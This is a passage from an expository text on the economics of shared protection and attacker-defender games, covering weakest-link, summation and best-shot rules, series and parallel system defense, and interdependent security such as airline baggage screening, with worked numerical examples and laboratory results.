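Someone acting alone would stop adding effort when the benefit of a little more equals its cost, *v*ᵢ*P*′(*x*) = *c*ᵢ, where *P*′ is the rate at which effort raises the probability. The higher the ratio of benefit to cost, *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ, the more effort they would make before stopping.

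In an invented example, a hotel and a farm share an island. A flood would cost the hotel 100 and the farm 20. A unit of effort costs the hotel 10 but the farm only 5, because the farm owns a digger. A flood is certain without protection, and each unit of protection cuts its probability to 37 percent of the previous level. Acting alone, the hotel would stop at ln(100/10) = 2.30 units and the farm at ln(20/5) = 1.39.

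The table shows every equilibrium under summation and best shot, but only the two extreme equilibria under weakest link. The total cost is both parties' expected flood damage plus their spending on effort.

| Rule | Hotel's effort | Farm's effort | Chance of flood | Total cost | Lowest possible total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 2.30 | 0 | 10% | 35.0 | 20.9 |
| Weakest link, highest equilibrium | 1.39 | 1.39 | 25% | 50.8 | 46.2 |
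| Weakest link, lowest equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 100% | 120.0 | 46.2 |
| Best shot, hotel builds | 2.30 | 0 | 10% | 35.0 | 20.9 |
| Best shot, farm builds | 0 | 1.39 | 25% | 36.9 | 20.9 |

Under summation, the contributor with the higher ratio of benefit to cost provides all the protection. If the farm built 1.39 units, the hotel would add 0.91 to reach its own stopping point of 2.30. The total would then be more than the farm was willing to pay for, so the farm would cut back until the hotel was building everything. The hotel's 2.30 units are too few, and the farm could build them at half the price. Total cost would be lowest if the farm built 3.18 units and the hotel built none.

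Under the weakest-link rule, the contributor with the lower ratio sets the highest level that the two can sustain. The farm won't go above 1.39, and the hotel has no reason to build higher than the farm. The best level for the two together is 2.08. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) shows that between the two stopping points one side can gain only at the other's expense. Raising both stretches from 1.39 to 2.08 would leave the hotel 5.6 better off and the farm about 1 worse off.

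Protection also costs more under this rule because everyone has to pay for it. Even at the best level of protection, the chance of a flood is 12.5 percent, compared with 4 percent under summation.

### Many equilibria under weakest link

If the hotel expects the farm to build 1 unit, it will build 1 unit too, because a lower wall would let in more water and a higher one would waste money. The farm reasons the same way, so it is an equilibrium for both to build 1 unit. Any other common level from 0 to 1.39 is also an equilibrium. If each expects the other to build nothing, neither builds anything, although both would be better off at 1.39.

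Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the highest of these levels, because everyone prefers it to the others. The argument is strongest when they move in turn. If the hotel builds first, it knows that the farm will match it up to 1.39, so it builds to 1.39. Varian shows that this is the only equilibrium when they move in turn. When people choose at the same time, they cannot work out from the game alone which level to expect.

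Coordination is even harder when contributors don't know one another's costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2019) study this case in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* and find that everybody benefits if even one person's costs are likely to be lower.

### Free-riding under best shot

Free-riding, or benefiting from protection that others pay for, is most tempting under best shot because a second contributor can't add to what the first has built. If the farm has built 1.39 units, the hotel would need to build a separate 2.30 units to improve on that. This would cost 23 and reduce the hotel's expected damage by only 15, so the hotel accepts the farm's lower wall.

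Varian treats best shot as equivalent to summation, with the higher-ratio contributor making all the effort. That is one equilibrium, but there can be another in which the farm is the only builder. In *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, Cornes and Hartley (2007) prove in a related model that there is one equilibrium for each person whose preferred level is high enough to satisfy everyone else. If several people qualify, each would prefer one of the others to act.

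In their example, two people each have an income of 8, and each person's satisfaction is the income they keep multiplied by the level of protection. Under best shot, one spends 4 and the other spends nothing, so their satisfaction is 16 and 32 respectively. Under summation, they would share the work and spend about 2.7 each. The complete free-riding under summation in Varian's model therefore depends on its assumption that each unit of effort is equally burdensome, however much someone has already spent.

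Cornes and Hartley also show that the person who expects to provide the protection can gain by paying the other to do it. If that person hands over 4 units of income, the other has 12 and will spend 6 on protection, because the payer is now the poorer of the two and would provide too little. The scores rise to 24 for the payer and 36 for the other.

Under best shot, waste arises because the sole builder ignores the benefit to others, and sometimes because the wrong person builds. Having only one contributor is not itself wasteful, since a second wall would add nothing.

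### Fines, standards and subsidies

Under summation, Varian proposes fining the contributor who can reduce the risk most cheaply. If a flood occurs, the farm pays a fine equal to the hotel's loss of 100. The farm then has the combined 120 at stake, so it builds the ideal 3.18 units. The fine can go to the hotel as compensation. This leaves the hotel no reason to build, but ideally it wouldn't build in this case. Varian warns that a payment larger than the loss could make people want to be harmed.

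Compensation fails under weakest link because both contributors have to make an effort. If the farm had to cover all the hotel's losses, the hotel would leave its shore undefended and the island would flood. Varian instead recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and a contributor pays for the other's losses only if it falls short. With the standard at 2.08, each side meets it if it expects the other to do so. Other equilibria remain, but the standard gives both sides the same level to aim for.

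A subsidy can also work. If the hotel pays half the farm's building costs, the farm's cost per unit falls to 2.5 and the hotel's rises to 12.5. Both then want 2.08 units. Compared with the highest voluntary equilibrium, the farm's total cost falls from 11.9 to 7.7 and the hotel's from 38.9 to 38.5. Barbieri and Malueg find that a similar remedy, transferring better technology to other contributors, can bring large gains but is useless under some distributions of costs.

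The order of moves matters under summation too. If the hotel can publicly commit to building nothing, the farm has to build 1.39 units. This saves the hotel money but raises the chance of a flood from 10 to 25 percent. Varian therefore advises having the contributor with the lower ratio move first.

### Larger groups

Varian finds that adding identical contributors does not raise the level of protection under summation. Ten hotels like the one in the example would still build only 2.30 units between them, although the best total would rise from 2.30 to 4.61. Under weakest link, the highest equilibrium and the best level are both 2.30 per hotel, however many hotels there are.

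The result changes if everyone has the same amount at stake but newcomers' costs vary at random. A larger group is then likely to be better protected under summation, where the person with the lowest cost determines the level of protection, but worse protected under weakest link, where the person with the highest cost determines it.

### Between the three rules

Few real cases fit one rule exactly. A low stretch of sea wall may let in only some of the water, and a second-best wall may still slow a flood. Cornes and Hartley cover such cases with the formula

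*X* = (*x*₁^ρ + *x*₂^ρ + … + *x*ₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

which can also give some people's contributions more weight than others'. If ρ is 1, the formula gives the sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, *X* approaches the smallest contribution, and as ρ rises towards infinity, it approaches the largest. Economists call the cases below 1 "weaker link" and those above 1 "better shot". The table shows how the formula combines contributions of 1 and 4.

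| ρ | Rule | Protection | If the smaller contribution rises by 1 | If the larger rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Weakest link | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | Weaker link | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 1 | Summation | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Better shot | 4.12 | 4.47 | 5.10 |
| ∞ | Best shot | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Hirshleifer suggests a simpler way to cover the cases between weakest link and summation, which is to rank the contributions by size and give the larger ones less weight.

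Under standard assumptions about preferences, a weaker-link game has only one equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley use this to ask which of the many weakest-link equilibria is most plausible. They let ρ fall and follow the single equilibrium to its limit. For the two people with incomes of 8, the limit is about 2.7 each, although they could sustain 4. For ten such people, it is only 0.7 each. As long as contributions can substitute for one another even slightly, an extra unit from one of *n* equal contributors raises the group's protection by only about 1/*n* of a unit. These results cast doubt on Hirshleifer's prediction, especially for large groups.

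Better-shot games usually have several equilibria. In the version that Cornes and Hartley solve, when ρ is high enough, each equilibrium has only one contributor, as in best-shot games.

### What people do in experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in the laboratory. When subjects moved in turn, the results strongly supported the prediction that free-riding is least under weakest link and greatest under best shot. When subjects chose simultaneously, their behavior only partly approached the theoretical ideal.

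Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, looked more closely at best shot and summation. Their 126 student subjects played 14 rounds in pairs with changing partners. Each player could buy units of a shared investment for 10 cents each. Acting alone, one player in each pair would do best to buy nine units and the other eight. If the nine-unit player moves first and both care only about money, that player should buy nothing and leave the other to buy eight, under either rule. The first mover would then earn $1.14 and the second mover $0.35.

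In the last five rounds, 61 percent of best-shot pairs ended up at this outcome, compared with 17 percent of summation pairs who moved in turn. When summation pairs chose simultaneously, the first player was predicted to buy all nine units, but this happened only 1 percent of the time. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people resist an unequal outcome when a fairer one would also leave the disadvantaged player better off. The two players can share the purchase under summation, but sharing wastes money under best shot because only the larger purchase counts. The average level of the shared good in the last five rounds was similar in all three games, between 6.6 and 7.3 units, so the rule mainly affected who paid.

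*One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) compared weakest link with summation in larger groups. In the experiment, 580 students in Vienna played in groups of ten, and each student had 20 tokens. If a group missed its threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold was at least 15 tokens from every member under weakest link and 150 tokens in total under summation. Some groups knew the threshold, while others knew only its range. Each student played once without communication and once in a new group, after all its members had made nonbinding pledges.

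| Threshold per person | Weakest link, no pledges | Weakest link, pledges | Summation, no pledges | Summation, pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: 15 | 30% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Between 10 and 20 | 2% | 15% | 37% | 50% |

The percentages are average chances of reaching the threshold. With a known threshold and pledges, weakest-link groups did better than summation groups, and 99 percent of the students contributed at least 15 tokens. This fits Varian's point that a clear standard helps people coordinate. But when the threshold was uncertain, weakest-link groups nearly always failed. With pledges, even a narrow range of 14 to 16 cut their chances from 90 to 46 percent.

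Uncertainty barely changed the average contribution, but it increased the number of very low contributions, which other members could not make up for under weakest link. About 5 percent of the students in the uncertain weakest-link groups contributed nothing after the pledges. At that rate, a random group of ten has a 40 percent chance of including at least one person who contributes nothing. In the experiment, four of the ten groups had a member who contributed too little to meet any possible threshold.

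The summation result is less certain. With ten groups under each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, uncertainty about the threshold reduced success under summation from 80 to 7 percent. Their subjects contributed about half of what they had pledged, while those in Vienna mostly kept their pledges. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the five practice rounds in the earlier experiments may have taught people not to trust pledges.

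### Which rule fits which protection

The right rule depends on who benefits from each person's effort. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) lists dike building, disease control, peacekeeping and computer virus control among the many cases closer to weakest link or best shot than to a simple sum.

| Protection | Closest rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Money for a shared patrol | Summation | Each contribution buys more patrol hours |
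| Screening passengers at connected airports | Weakest link | A hijacker can board at the laxest airport |
| Eradicating a disease | Weakest link | One remaining outbreak can spread again |
| Discovering how an attack works | Best shot | One good analysis is enough if others can read it |
| Writing a software fix | Best shot | Everyone can use the best fix |
| Installing a fix on a shared network | Weakest link | One unfixed machine can expose the rest |

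The last two rows describe parts of the same repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies independently try to fix a flaw and each has a 50 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent. If 100 people then each look after one machine on a network, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of installing the fix on time, the chance that they all do so is 37 percent. Having more participants therefore raises the chance that a fix exists but lowers the chance that every machine gets it on time.

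The two stages therefore need different remedies. To get a fix written, users can pay one capable programmer or make the software's maker liable for the damage. Getting it installed calls for a clear deadline, help for the slowest users, or automatic updates, because paying for a better fix does not protect a machine whose owner never installs it.

Neither stage fits its rule perfectly. Several programmers may each find part of the problem, which brings writing the fix closer to summation. An installed fix usually protects a machine from direct attack even if its neighbors lack it, so installation is often a weaker-link case. If machines don't share a network or any data, each owner's effort may protect only that owner, unless an attacker chooses among the machines.

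People can sometimes escape a weakest link by separating themselves from their neighbors, much as a company does by putting a firewall around its own machines. Brooks points out that a householder on Anarchia could build a wall around their own plot. Suppose two owners split a square island in half. Each has a coast as long as two sides of the island, and enclosing one half takes a wall three sides long. The first owner therefore has to build 50% more wall for protection that doesn't depend on the second. If both owners want protection, walling their halves separately takes five sides of wall, because the second can use the wall down the middle, while a joint sea wall takes only four.

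## Systems that fail when one part fails

A sea wall around an island fails at its lowest stretch, and a strategic attacker will look for that stretch. A single owner who builds the whole wall has no neighbors to rely on or wait for, but still faces this problem. So does a defender who controls every part of a power grid, pipeline or computer network.

Targets with no physical connection can also form a system that fails when one part fails. *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) gives a political reason, which is that the public may judge a government by whether it stops every attack. The IRA announced, "We only have to be lucky once," after failing to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb at a Brighton hotel.

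### Series and parallel systems

Engineers speak of a series system when every part must work, and of a parallel system when one working part is enough. If part *i* withstands an attack with probability *h*ᵢ, and the parts hold or fail independently, the chance that the system survives an attack on all of them is

- *h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *h*ₙ in series;
- 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ) in parallel.

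As an illustration, suppose each part holds 99 times in 100. The table shows how often a series system survives.

| Number of parts | Attacker strikes every part | Attacker may strike only one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

Two such parts in parallel would both fail only once in 10,000 attacks. If the attacker gets only one attempt, the size of a series system makes no difference as long as its parts are equally strong. But if one of the hundred parts holds only 80 percent of the time, an attacker who knows this will strike it and succeed one time in five.

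Bier and Abhichandani (2003), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems*, looked for the defense of each structure that minimizes a determined attacker's chance of success. A series system fails when any part fails, so every part is equally valuable to the attacker. Against an attacker who sees the defenses and strikes once, the defender should therefore make all the defended parts equally hard to break. In a parallel system, the attacker has to break every part, so the defender can spend the money wherever it has the most effect.

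The two rules can lead the defender to spend the most on different parts. Suppose a plant has a pump and a control room, and an attack on either always succeeds if the defender spends nothing. Each unit of spending cuts the success probability to 61 percent of its previous level at the pump and to 37 percent at the control room. The defender has 3 units. If the plant needs both parts, the best split is 2 units for the pump, which is harder to protect, and 1 for the control room. An attack on either then succeeds 37 percent of the time. If the plant can run on either part alone, the defender should spend all 3 units on the control room, and the attacker then succeeds 5 percent of the time.

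Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani (2005), in *Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values*, also count the value of the lost part, so the defender minimizes expected damage instead of the chance of failure. In a series system facing one informed attack, the best defense is again the minmax allocation, so the defender should protect an expensive transformer more than a cheap switch even if the grid needs both.

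Most real systems combine series and parallel structures. Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, handle many of these by replacing each series or parallel group with a single part and repeating until one part is left. They assume that defensive spending raises the cost of an attack but doesn't change its chance of success. The attacker tries one part at a time and stops when the outcome is settled. The defender tries to make the cheapest plan of attack as expensive as possible.

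In an invented example, an attack on part A costs 10 and succeeds half the time, while an attack on part B costs 5 and succeeds one time in five. If the parts are in series, the attacker should start with A, which costs less per expected success. The expected cost is 12.5, compared with 13 for starting with B. If the parts are in parallel, the attacker needs to break both and should start with B, because a failure there ends the attempt after spending only 5. The expected cost is then 7, compared with 12.5 for starting with A.

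Azaiez and Bier acknowledge that raising the attacker's costs can be wasteful if those costs already exceed what any attacker could pay. They also note that some computer attacks cost almost nothing, and that in those cases it makes more sense to model defense as lowering an attack's chance of success.

Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009), in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, warn that analysts will overestimate the value of a new defense if they rerun a reliability analysis without changing the attack. For example, if every US post office were known to sterilize its mail, an attacker might send anthrax by private courier.

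### Contests in which the attacker needs one win

In the models above, the attacker responds to defenses already in place. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) have both sides simultaneously choose how much effort to put into each of several fronts. The defender wins a prize worth *v*ᴅ for holding every front, and the attacker wins one worth *v*ᴀ for breaking through on any front. Neither side has a fixed budget, but both pay for their effort. The defender's chance of holding a front equals the defender's share of the total effort there, and once efforts are set, the outcome on each front is independent of the others.

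Each additional front gives the attacker another chance to bring down the whole system. Because the returns to effort diminish at each front, the attacker does best to attack all of them equally. If the defender's prize is large enough to make fighting worthwhile, the defender holds any one front with probability *v*ᴅ/(*v*ᴀ + *v*ᴅ), and all *n* fronts with that probability raised to the power *n*.

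The table takes a defender's prize of 200 and an attacker's prize of 40.

| Fronts | Chance of holding all | Defender's expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 139 |
| 2 | 69% | 93 |
| 4 | 48% | 32 |
| 6 | 33% | 0 |

With more than six fronts, the defender's expected gain stays at zero, and the defender sometimes surrenders by spending nothing on any front. The probability of surrender is 1 − *v*ᴅ/((*n* − 1)*v*ᴀ), or 50 percent with 11 fronts. Always surrendering would not be an equilibrium, because the attacker would then spend almost nothing and the defender could win by spending little. Clark and Konrad find that the defender's gain falls to zero when there are many fronts, even if the defender has an advantage on each one.

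In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2010) assume that the side that sends more force to a target wins it for certain, as in Colonel Blotto. Both sides therefore have to randomize. In every equilibrium of a series network, the attacker strikes at most one target.

The attacker strikes only one target because the defender can draw one random level of force and use it at every target. An attack with 30 units then succeeds at one target only if it would have succeeded at all the others, so striking a second target with the same force would take twice the force without improving the odds. The attacker chooses the target at random, since the defender would reinforce a predictable one.

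If *v*ᴅ is larger than *nv*ᴀ, the defender always protects the network and the attacker sometimes stays away. With four targets, a defender's prize of 200 and an attacker's prize of 40, the attacker strikes 80 percent of the time. If *v*ᴅ is smaller than *nv*ᴀ, the attacker always strikes and the defender leaves everything undefended with probability 1 − *v*ᴅ/(*nv*ᴀ). In the same example, raising the attacker's prize to 80 makes that probability 37.5 percent.

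The two models thus imply opposite strategies for the attacker because they treat repeated attempts differently. In Clark and Konrad's model, striking another target gives the attacker another chance to succeed, but in Kovenock and Roberson's, the defender can arrange its defenses to prevent this. The attacker still strikes at most one target in the model by Arce and colleagues, where a terrorist group can use conventional weapons or suicide attackers, who do more damage for the resources spent. The group doesn't always use the more efficient method.

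### A laboratory test

In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) tested both models with 96 students at Purdue University. An attacker and a defender divided tokens among four boxes. The defender earned 200 tokens for holding all four, and the attacker earned either 40 or 80 for winning at least one. Both players lost the tokens they spent.

Under the lottery rule, which follows Clark and Konrad, a player's chance of winning a box equalled their share of the tokens in it. Under the auction rule, which follows Kovenock and Roberson, whoever put more tokens in a box won it. Students played 20 rounds with each value of the attacker's prize, switched roles after ten rounds, and faced a random opponent each round. The table gives the results, with the theoretical predictions in brackets.

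| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker strikes at most one box | Defender covers all four | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 54% (0%) | 92% (100%) | 51% (52%) |
| Lottery, 80 | 51% (0%) | 84% (83%) | 68% (74%) |
| Auction, 40 | 89% (100%) | 87% (100%) | 33% (40%) |
| Auction, 80 | 81% (100%) | 62% (63%) | 68% (69%) |

The defenders' choices about when to cover all four boxes were close to the predictions. With the auction rule and the larger prize, they abandoned all four 30 percent of the time, compared with the predicted 37.5 percent. The attackers concentrated on one box or none under the auction rule, as the theory predicts, but they also did so more than half the time under the lottery rule, where the theory predicts that they attack all four.

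Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people find it natural to concentrate on one target when one win is enough. If so, the attackers' behavior under the auction rule is weaker support for the theory, because they would behave the same way out of habit, without any strategic reasoning.

It is unclear how much this habit cost the attackers under the lottery rule. Among attackers who did not greatly overspend, striking all four boxes earned an average of 6.7 tokens with the smaller prize, compared with 3.8 for striking one. With the larger prize, the averages were 29.5 and 23.4. When Kovenock and colleagues included the heavy spenders, who often struck all four boxes, the difference almost disappeared.

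### Defend, attack, then operate what remains

Few infrastructure systems simply work or fail. After losing a power line, for example, a grid operator can reroute electricity and cut off only some customers. Brown and colleagues include this response in a three-stage model. The defender chooses which parts to protect, the attacker sees the choice and destroys some of the others, and the operator then runs what remains as cheaply as possible. In symbols, the problem is

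min over *w* of {max over *x* of [min over *y* of cost]},

where *w* is the defense, *x* the attack and *y* the way of operating the damaged system. The cost includes a penalty for demand that goes unmet.

The test case is a hypothetical grid with 69 power lines. The attacker can destroy four lines, and the defender can make eight invulnerable, which allows more than eight billion possible defenses. To avoid checking them all, the method starts with one defense and calculates the most damaging attack against it. It then looks for a defense that does better against every attack found so far, calculates the worst attack on that one, and repeats until no improvement is possible.

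With no defense, the worst attack costs $915,023 an hour, at a penalty of $1,000 for each megawatt-hour not delivered. The best defense with eight protections reduces the cost of the worst attack to $421,028 an hour and protects only two of the four lines in the original attack. The attacker then has no reason to strike the other two, because they did so much damage only in combination with the lines that are now protected. Protecting all four lines first and then using the other four protections as well as possible reduces the cost only to $538,192 an hour.

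The simplified example assumes that only lines can be attacked, all lines take equally long to repair, and protection never fails. In 2006, Brown and colleagues could solve the three-stage problem only for grids of modest size, but they could find the worst attack on much larger ones. Arce and colleagues also object to models in which the attacker always sees the defenses, since defenders can often hide their forces or move them quickly.

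### Defenses that work against several kinds of attack

The parts of a series system need not be physical. A company may be exposed to phishing, malware and ransomware, and one successful attack of any kind may be enough to compromise it. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) studies a defender whose resources can each work against several kinds of attack, while the attacker needs a separate resource for each kind.

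Later work builds on a result for *n* identical targets, all of which the defender must hold. As in other General Lotto games, each side has to keep to its budget only on average, and the larger force wins at each target. If the attacker's budget is *Y* and the defender's is *X*, the result depends on α = *nY*/*X*. The defender's chance of holding every target is 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if it is larger. With equal budgets and ten targets, this chance is 5 percent. The defender's budget has to grow in proportion to the number of targets to keep the odds the same.

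In the new model, α is the sum of *Y*ᵢ/*z*ᵢ over all kinds of attack, where *Y*ᵢ is the attacker's budget for kind *i* and *z*ᵢ is the average effective defense against it. The defender divides each resource among the kinds of attack to minimize α.

Suppose the attacker has 3 units for phishing and 1 for malware. The defender has 2 units that work only against phishing and 6 that work only against malware. That gives α = 3/2 + 1/6, and the defender is safe 30 percent of the time. If the 6 units also worked against phishing, at 80 percent of full effectiveness, the defender should move about half of them to phishing defense, which would raise the chance of being safe to 49 percent.

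The flexible resource can't do worse in this comparison, because the defender could still use all of it against malware. A fairer comparison would include price. In the example, 2.7 flexible units would protect the company as well as 6 single-purpose ones, so flexible units are worth buying if each costs less than about 2.2 times as much as a single-purpose unit.

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn prove that their formula is exact for two kinds of attack when one of the defender's resources is specialized and the other is flexible. For larger numbers, they prove only upper and lower limits on the defender's chance of success. In a numerical test with five kinds of attack, the limits differed by less than 0.00000003.

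### Redundancy compared with hardening

A defender can also add backup parts, which turns a series system into a chain of parallel groups. Suppose an attacker strikes all ten parts of a series system, and each part, even when fully hardened, holds 90 percent of the time. The system survives 35 percent of the attacks. If each part has an equally strong backup and the attacker strikes the backups too, at least one part of each pair holds 99 percent of the time, and the system survives 90 percent of the attacks.

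Redundancy helps less when hardening has no such limit. Under the exponential formula from earlier sections, *p* = *A*e^(−β*c*), splitting the money for one part between two copies gives the attacker a chance of *A*²e^(−β*c*) of breaking both. If an attack on an unprotected part always succeeds, *A* is 1 and the backup is no better than spending the same money on a single part. If *A* is one-half, the backup halves the risk. With β equal to 1, 0.69 additional units of hardening would have the same effect, so the backup is the better choice if it costs less than that.

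A backup can also make the attacker commit more force. In Kovenock and Roberson's contest, the attacker has to send force to every copy in a parallel group, while the defender needs to protect only one copy, chosen at random. A group of *m* copies therefore adds only 1/*m* to the system's exposure, while a part without a backup adds 1. When the defender has the advantage, the defender's expected gain is *v*ᴅ minus *v*ᴀ times the total exposure. With four essential parts and prizes of 200 for the defender and 40 for the attacker, the gain is 40. Giving every part a backup raises it to 120, so each backup adds 20. A second backup for each part adds only 6.7.

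These benefits shrink if the copies share a weakness. In the ten-part example, if half of each part's 10 percent chance of failure comes from a flaw that its backup also has, the system with backups survives only 58 percent of the attacks instead of 90 percent. Two servers running the same software may therefore provide much less protection than two running different software.

Redundancy also has to be in the right place. Brown and colleagues studied the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, where two storage sites supply refineries, ports and pipelines. Much of the distribution network had alternative routes, but these were of little use because an attacker could stop all deliveries by destroying the two storage sites, which had no substitute. Once the defender protected the sites and a central set of connections, an attacker had to destroy at least seven other components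 to cut maximum output below half. Securing a ten-mile zone around each site preserved three-quarters of capacity no matter how many other components were lost.

Brown and colleagues point out that companies often save money by removing spare routes from their supply chains, until the loss of any link can cut off some customers. Adding a few alternative routes or moving reserve capacity may cost little, whereas hardening every warehouse and road would be expensive.

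Backups help when the attacker wants to stop a service, but they can make theft easier. A hospital with two copies of its patient records can keep working if an attacker destroys one. However, a thief needs only one copy, so the two copies form a series system when the goal is to keep the records secret.

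## Independent defenders: pushing attacks elsewhere and depending on others

A hospital that secures its own records may divert a thief to a less secure hospital. But if the two share a network, the same security may protect both, because a thief who breaks into either can reach the other. Defenders who consider only their own losses tend to overspend on security when it diverts attacks to others, and to underspend when it protects others too.

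### Two owners and a lock

In a hypothetical example, two owners each hold an asset worth 10. A lock costs 3 and cuts an attack's chance of success from 100 to 80 percent. The attacker strikes once, choosing the easier asset, and picks at random if they are equally easy. The table shows one owner's expected cost, including the price of any lock.

| | Other owner has no lock | Other owner has a lock |
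|---|---|---|
| No lock | 5 | 10 |
| Lock | 3 | 7 |

An owner with the only lock pays 3 and escapes attack, while the other loses 10. If both buy locks, the attacker tosses a coin again, and each owner expects to lose 4 on top of the 3 spent on the lock. A lock leaves its buyer 2 better off if the other owner has none and 3 better off if the other has one, so both buy. Together they expect to lose 14, compared with 10 without locks. The locks reduce the expected damage from 10 to 8 but cost 6, so someone who owned both assets wouldn't buy any.

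The waste can grow with the number of owners. If 100 owners all have locks, they have spent 300 in total to reduce the expected damage by 2. None of them would remove their lock, because the attacker would then be certain to choose them. Nobody having a lock is also an equilibrium, since each owner would then expect to lose only 0.1. But if all but three owners had locks, each of those three would expect to lose 3.3 and would want a lock too.

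Bier finds the same problem in the model with Oliveros and Samuelson, where owners choose how much to spend without knowing which target the attacker prefers. Each owner's spending makes an attack on the others more likely, so they spend more too. Bier calls this a "security race". A single defender of many identical targets would avoid it. As the number of targets grows, the chance of an attack on any one of them eventually becomes too small to justify the cost of protecting it, so the best policy is to protect none. Separate owners may keep spending to make the attacker prefer someone else's target, and their total spending can grow without limit as their number rises.

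How much they waste depends on how readily the attacker switches targets. In the lock example, a slight difference in protection determines which target the attacker chooses. Suppose instead that two shop owners would each lose 100, and that each unit of protection costs 10 and cuts the success probability to 37 percent of its previous level. As in the earlier example of the museum and the station, the attacker has unknown preferences, and chooses the first shop with probability *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂). A single owner of both shops would buy 1.6 units for each, for a total expected cost of 52.2. Separate owners would buy 2.0 units each, for a total of 53.6, which is only about 3 percent higher.

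Mathews and Lowenberg (2012) report in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack* that laboratory experiments by Cadigan and Schmitt confirmed that defenders overspend when their protection harms others. In *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent*, Deck, Foster and Song (2012) compare the race between two separate defenders to an auction in which every bidder pays, even the loser, because the attacker strikes the weaker target and neither defender gets back what it spent.

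### When one owner's weakness endangers another

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag containing it had entered the airline system in Malta and reached the plane in London by way of Frankfurt, without being inspected at either airport. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this problem. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. Kunreuther and Heal noted that, at the time, only El Al inspected transferred bags.

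Suppose two identical airlines each choose whether to screen their bags. An airline that doesn't screen its bags has a probability *p* of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a probability *q* of passing on a bomb that explodes on the other airline's plane. Either explosion causes a loss of *L*, and a second explosion adds nothing to the loss. Screening costs *c* and removes both risks from the airline's own bags.

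The table shows one airline's expected cost when the loss is 1,000, the direct risk is 0.1, the spillover risk is 0.2 and screening costs 90.

| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | *c* = 90 | *c* + *qL* = 290 |
| Doesn't screen | *pL* = 100 | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* = 280 |

Screening saves an airline 10 if the other airline also screens, but leaves it 10 worse off if the other doesn't, because it pays for protection and may still lose the plane to a transferred bomb. There are therefore two equilibria: both airlines screen, at a total cost of 180, or neither does, at a total cost of 560.

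An airline gains by screening if *c* is below *pL* when the other airline also screens, but only if *c* is below *pL*(1 − *q*) when the other doesn't. With these numbers, both airlines screening and neither screening are both equilibria when screening costs between 80 and 100. Below 80, each airline screens whatever the other does. Above 100, neither screens, although both would be better off if they both did at any cost up to 280.

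Adding more airlines changes little, because each airline then divides its transferred bags among more planes. Even with very many airlines, the lower end of the range rises only from 80 to about 82. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with computer networks, where a hacker who reaches one machine can often reach all the others, so the incentive to protect one machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

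Suppose a network has 11 machines with the same potential loss and direct risk, and each unprotected machine has a 20 percent chance of infecting any other. Protection stops direct attacks but not infections from inside the network. Protecting a machine is worth 100 to its owner if all the others are protected, but only about 11 if none are.

### Tipping

Because of these incentives, some owners can sometimes change what everyone does. If protection costs 40 per machine in the network example, nobody will buy it while all the others are unprotected. But once six owners have protected their machines, protection is worth 41 to each of the other five, so they buy it too. With only five machines protected, it would be worth 33 to each remaining owner, so six is the critical mass. If a subsidy persuades six owners to buy protection, they will keep paying for it after the subsidy ends, because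 protection is worth 100 to each owner once everyone else has it.

Kunreuther and Heal take the idea of tipping from the economist Thomas Schelling. In their model of identical airlines, either all screen or none do. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) allows owners to differ and gives conditions for tipping and for cascades, in which one owner's investment leads another to invest, and so on. If screening cost one of the two airlines 70 and the other 90, the first would screen whatever the other did, which would make screening worthwhile for the second.

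The 2002 model holds the risks *p* and *q* fixed, so a terrorist who finds that one airline screens doesn't try another. If terrorists did switch, each airline that began screening would increase the danger to those that hadn't, and so give them a stronger reason to start.

### Which effect is stronger

Deflection and contagion can occur together, and the balance between them determines whether owners spend too much or too little. Suppose, in a variation on the lock example, that a lock costs 1.5 and a successful attack on one asset sometimes spreads to the other, even if that one has a lock.

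| Chance that a successful attack spreads | Total cost without locks | Total cost with two locks | What the owners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 11.0 | Both buy locks |
| 60% | 16.0 | 15.8 | Both buy locks |
| 90% | 19.0 | 18.2 | Both buy locks, or neither does |

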